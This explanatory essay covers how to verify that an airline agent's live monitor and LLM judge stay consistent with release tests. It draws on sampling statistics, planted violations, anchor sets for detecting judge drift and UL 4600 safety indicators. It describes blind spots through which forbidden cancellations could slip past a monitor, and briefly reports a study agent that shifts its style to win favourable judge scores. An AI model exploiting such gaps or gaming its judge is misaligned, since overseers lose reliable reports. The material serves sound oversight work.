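Live traces include situations that the testers didn't anticipate. The oracle can judge them only where it doesn't need a prepared answer. For a completed cancellation, it can look up the login, the owner and the fare conditions, then compare its verdict with the monitor's. To decide whether the agent should have cancelled a booking that it left alone, a person has to read the conversation and write down the correct outcome. At five minutes each, 3,000 conversations would take 250 hours, so the airline should review only a small sample this way.

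Suppose the airline draws n live traces at random and the two checks agree on all of them. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 3,000 traces contains no disagreements, the disagreement rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A sample of 300 with no disagreements would only show that the rate is below about 1%. One disagreement in the 3,000 traces would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%. The calculation assumes that the sample is random and the traces are independent, so 3,000 conversations from one busy afternoon would be weaker evidence.

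### Why rare violations need a separate sample

A limit of 0.1% can be too loose for a safety property. If the agent has 100,000 conversations a day, 0.1% is 100 a day. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 breaks the rule and the monitor misses every violation. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain three violations on average, but there is about a 5% chance that it would contain none. The checks could then agree on the whole sample even though the monitor catches no violations.

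The airline can learn more from the same number of traces by sampling only conversations where a violation is possible. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 daily conversations end with a cancelled booking. If the airline samples 3,000 of these over several days and finds no disagreement, the limit is 0.1% of cancellations, or about two a day instead of 100. It could also check every cancelled economy booking that was between 12 and 24 hours old, since an outdated window would show up there.

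The engineer should select these cases from the bookings database, not from the monitor's list of cancellations. If the monitor ignores the rebooking tool, its list will omit the cases that would reveal the fault.

To estimate the overall disagreement rate from an enriched sample, the airline must weight each trace by the number of traces it represents, as in the earlier sample of scores just below the threshold. If it checks 500 of the 98,000 conversations without a cancellation, each counts as 196. A single disagreement among them would add 196 disagreements to the daily estimate, so that part of the estimate is very uncertain.

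### Planting known violations

The airline can create violations instead of waiting for them. The agent will normally refuse to break the rule, so an engineer has to take its place. The engineer uses a test account to book an economy seat on a flight that the airline doesn't sell, waits 18 hours, and runs a script that calls the cancellation tool. The live control should reject the call, and the monitor should report the attempt. To test whether the monitor also reports completed violations, the engineer has to exempt the test account from the live control for that run.

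Each planted violation should target a particular form of divergence:

| Planted violation | What a missing report would suggest |
|---|---|
| Cancelling an 18-hour-old economy booking | The monitor has the wrong rule |
| Cancelling the same kind of booking through the rebooking tool | The monitor doesn't cover that path |
| Logging out in the app, then cancelling in the chat | The monitor doesn't receive the logout |
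| Giving a reason that the insurance clearly excludes | The judge or its prompt is too lenient |
| Replaying a conversation that scored 0.85 at release, when the monitor flagged scores above 0.8 | The threshold or the judge has changed |

The engineer should run the release test's oracle on the same traces as the monitor. The two have diverged if only the oracle detects a violation, and they share an error if both miss one.

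A few known violations are enough to expose a very bad evaluator, as 11 forbidden database changes did for GPT-4.1 mini in the study by Im. Showing that an evaluator is good takes more cases. If a monitor reports all 11 planted violations, its true catch rate could still be as low as 76%, since a monitor with that rate would report all 11 about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, it would have to report 59 out of 59 to show a catch rate of at least 95%. These figures apply only to violations like the planted ones, and real customers may find subtler ones.

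Few teams appear to have published tests of this kind. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026). Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only 9 reported an evaluation in live production. They list systematic testing of monitors as an open problem and recommend deliberately introducing faults, including incorrect tool use and several failures at once, to see whether a monitor can identify the cause.

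### When a provider changes the evaluator

Version identifiers are least reliable for a model that another company runs. The best-documented case involves the Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a text is. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used the API to rescore a public set of about 100,000 prompts that researchers had first scored in or before September 2020. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

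About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. A company that kept its 2020 test results and used the 2023 service as its monitor would, without changing anything itself, have had a monitor much more lenient than its tests.

The change also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a language model benchmark, kept each model's toxicity score from the time of its evaluation. The benchmark was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of 37 models, but 13 scores changed and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The service's maintainers had said they could not announce every update, so Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set and rescoring it whenever a new model joins a benchmark.

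*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a more recent but less convincing case. The study used GPT-4o to judge an agent that adjusted its answering style to get more favorable judgments, and measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. All eight runs in May showed a strong effect, but the same procedure with the same dated model name gave exactly zero in all eight runs in June.

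Liu concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. However, the requests went through a third-party service, and a rerun on 27 June through a different service showed the strong effect again. The original service may have supplied another model, or the zero results may have come from a technical fault. The model name in the log did not show the cause. Rescoring a few stored examples each day would have shown that something had changed.

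### Deciding whether the agent or the judge changed

When a judge's scores fall, either the agent has got worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set to tell these apart. The anchors are fixed examples that people labelled before monitoring began. A change in the agent can't affect them, so if the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge must have changed.

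In the main setup, an expensive judge scores 30% of the live items and one monitoring process watches for a fall in quality. A separate process handles the anchors:

1. The original judge scores all 200 anchors, and the software records the average gap between its scores and the human labels.
2. After every fifth live item, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random.
3. The software updates an evidence score according to how far the new gap differs from the original average.
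4. If the evidence score reaches a limit, the software reports that the judge has changed.

If y is the judge's score and h is the human label, both between 0 and 1, the gap is g = (y − h + 1)/2. Let q be the average gap under the original judge. The evidence that the judge has become harsher starts at E = 1 and changes after each anchor:

new E = old E × (1 + λ(q − g))

The software sets λ, which works like the size of a bet, using only earlier anchors. A second score, with q and g swapped, accumulates evidence that the judge has become more lenient.

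If the judge hasn't changed, each multiplier averages 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li tracks five qualities in two directions, which gives ten scores, and sets the limit at 100 for each. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, even if the team looks at the scores after every anchor.

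In a simplified example, suppose a new prompt makes the judge score every anchor 0.15 lower, and that every anchor originally had the average gap. The gap g then falls by 0.075. With λ = 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.075, so the evidence passes 100 after 64 anchors, or 320 live items. Real gaps vary between anchors, so the time to reach 100 also varies.

The software then assigns blame using the times of the two alarms and a waiting period, such as 300 live items:

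- If neither process raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm, or within the waiting period after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the quality alarm comes and the waiting period ends without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system", meaning that the agent got worse.

The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores, so the quality alarm may go off first even though the judge caused the drop.

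### How well the anchor method worked

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items built from two public datasets, one of chat answers and one of summaries. Most runs included a change after item 300. For the version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. For the prompt change, Li kept the same model but instructed it to score more strictly.

| | Chat answers | Summaries |
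|---|---|---|
| Judge version change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms with no change, anchor method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with no change, repeated standard test | 75% | 67% |

The paper gives the perfect result for summaries as 240 of 240, but its table contains only 120 such runs.

The last row gives the results of repeating an ordinary significance test after each new anchor, which Li describes as standard industry practice. One test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 27 independent tests have a 75% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75). Each simulated stream had 240 anchor scores, but the tests were not independent because they overlapped.

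Another of Li's tables gives a detection rate of 97% rather than 60 out of 60, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The new model was also a slightly more lenient judge, which could not have triggered the quality alarm because that alarm responds only to falling scores. This test therefore provides little evidence about whether the method assigns blame correctly, and the stricter prompt is a better test.

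Half of the 120 prompt-change runs also contained a real fall in quality. The method counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs because a changed judge makes the quality alarm unreliable. An airline that dismissed the alarm because of this verdict could miss a real problem with its agent. It should restore the old judge or recalibrate the new one, then rescore the recent conversations.

The method needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 live items, it detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs. Even the main setup took about 500 items to detect the change, and cost around 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. It also missed 17 of 60 drops in chat answer quality when the judge stayed the same.

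### What a stable average can hide

The evidence score follows the average gap, so it can miss a judge that has become harsher on some cases and more lenient on others. In Li's data, the two Gemini models' average scores for the correctness of chat answers differed by only 0.008, but the models scored 30% of the items differently. For a safety check, the airline should therefore also compare each anchor's new verdict with its original one.

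In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced judges that scored research proposals. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave the same score to 93% of the proposals. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed. Updates also don't shift scores in a consistent direction. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, one update to Claude Sonnet shifted scores by 45 points and the next shifted them by 133 points the other way.

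Before replacing a judge, Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls on anchors to answer three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge still distinguish good cases from bad ones? If not, the team should not use it.
2. Does it rank the cases differently? If so, the team should rescore the old cases or keep the old judge.
3. Has it only moved all the scores up or down? If so, the team can adjust the threshold.

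An anchor set can give a poor estimate of the size of a change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the two models put 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of a larger set. The airline should therefore also check a planned change of judge on recent live conversations.

Anchors also become outdated. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can start to agree less with people because the cases it receives have changed. The old anchors would not reveal this, so the airline should regularly label some new conversations and add them as a separate group.

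Reviewers' standards may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on pairs of AI models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month. After the researchers subtracted the trend in votes on other unchanged models, 0.19 points remained. The airline can make a similar correction by having its reviewers relabel some old anchors whenever they label new ones. If their verdicts on the old anchors have changed, their standards have changed too.

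### How much monitoring relies on indirect evidence

Anchors show whether a judge has changed, but they don't measure harm to live customers. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring often relies on indirect measures because correct answers arrive late or never. Common examples are changes in the incoming data, response times and LLM judge scores. Only two of the 94 sources they reviewed monitored whether the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes had changed. They conclude that existing methods are better at detecting visible changes than at showing whether those changes matter.

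The evidence is especially thin for generative AI. Of the 50 sources on it, 33 were websites for monitoring tools. Some of these reported large numbers of users, but that doesn't show that the tools detect problems accurately.

The review suggests comparing indirect measures with direct evidence once it arrives. The airline could sample both conversations that the monitor flagged and conversations that it passed, then check them a month later against complaints, corrected refunds and staff reviews. Without the passed conversations, the airline could measure false alarms but not missed violations.

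### Tying each safety claim to a live measurement

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, explicitly connects release evidence with live evidence. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard as claim-based. A manufacturer must write a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a broad claim, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe", into smaller claims supported by evidence.

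*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how UL 4600 keeps these claims under review. Each safety performance indicator is tied to one claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to respond. Lagging indicators count harm that has already occurred, such as crashes, while leading indicators give earlier warnings, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. The standard doesn't allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

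The standard wasn't written for customer-service agents, but the airline could borrow the idea. The thresholds here are invented:

| Claim | Live measurement | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The release test and monitor agree about cancellations | Verdicts on 3,000 sampled cancellations | they disagree on any |
| The monitor catches forbidden cancellations | Reports of 59 planted violations | any report is missing |
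| The judge still applies the policy as it did at release | Evidence score on the anchors | it reaches 100 |
| The agent rarely cancels a booking it shouldn't | Violations confirmed by complaints and refund audits | there is more than one per 10,000 cancellations |

The first three are leading indicators and the last is lagging. UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to link each indicator's data to the product version it came from and to consider updating the indicators when the software changes. For the airline, a low disagreement rate under version 7 of the rule would not support a claim about version 8.

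A claim can be false even when its indicator is within the limit. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-SPIs", which check the indicators themselves. One detects real losses that occurred without earlier warning. If a refund audit confirmed a forbidden cancellation while the airline's three leading indicators all looked normal, the airline would know that its measurements had missed something. The proposal is at an early stage, and the paper doesn't test it on a working fleet.

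A long period without alarms is also hard to interpret. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a formula that raises confidence in a claim while its indicator stays within the limit and lowers it after a violation. But a monitor with an outdated 24-hour window would also report no violations, so the formula would raise confidence without good reason. The airline should count periods without alarms as evidence only if the monitor has recently reported every planted violation.
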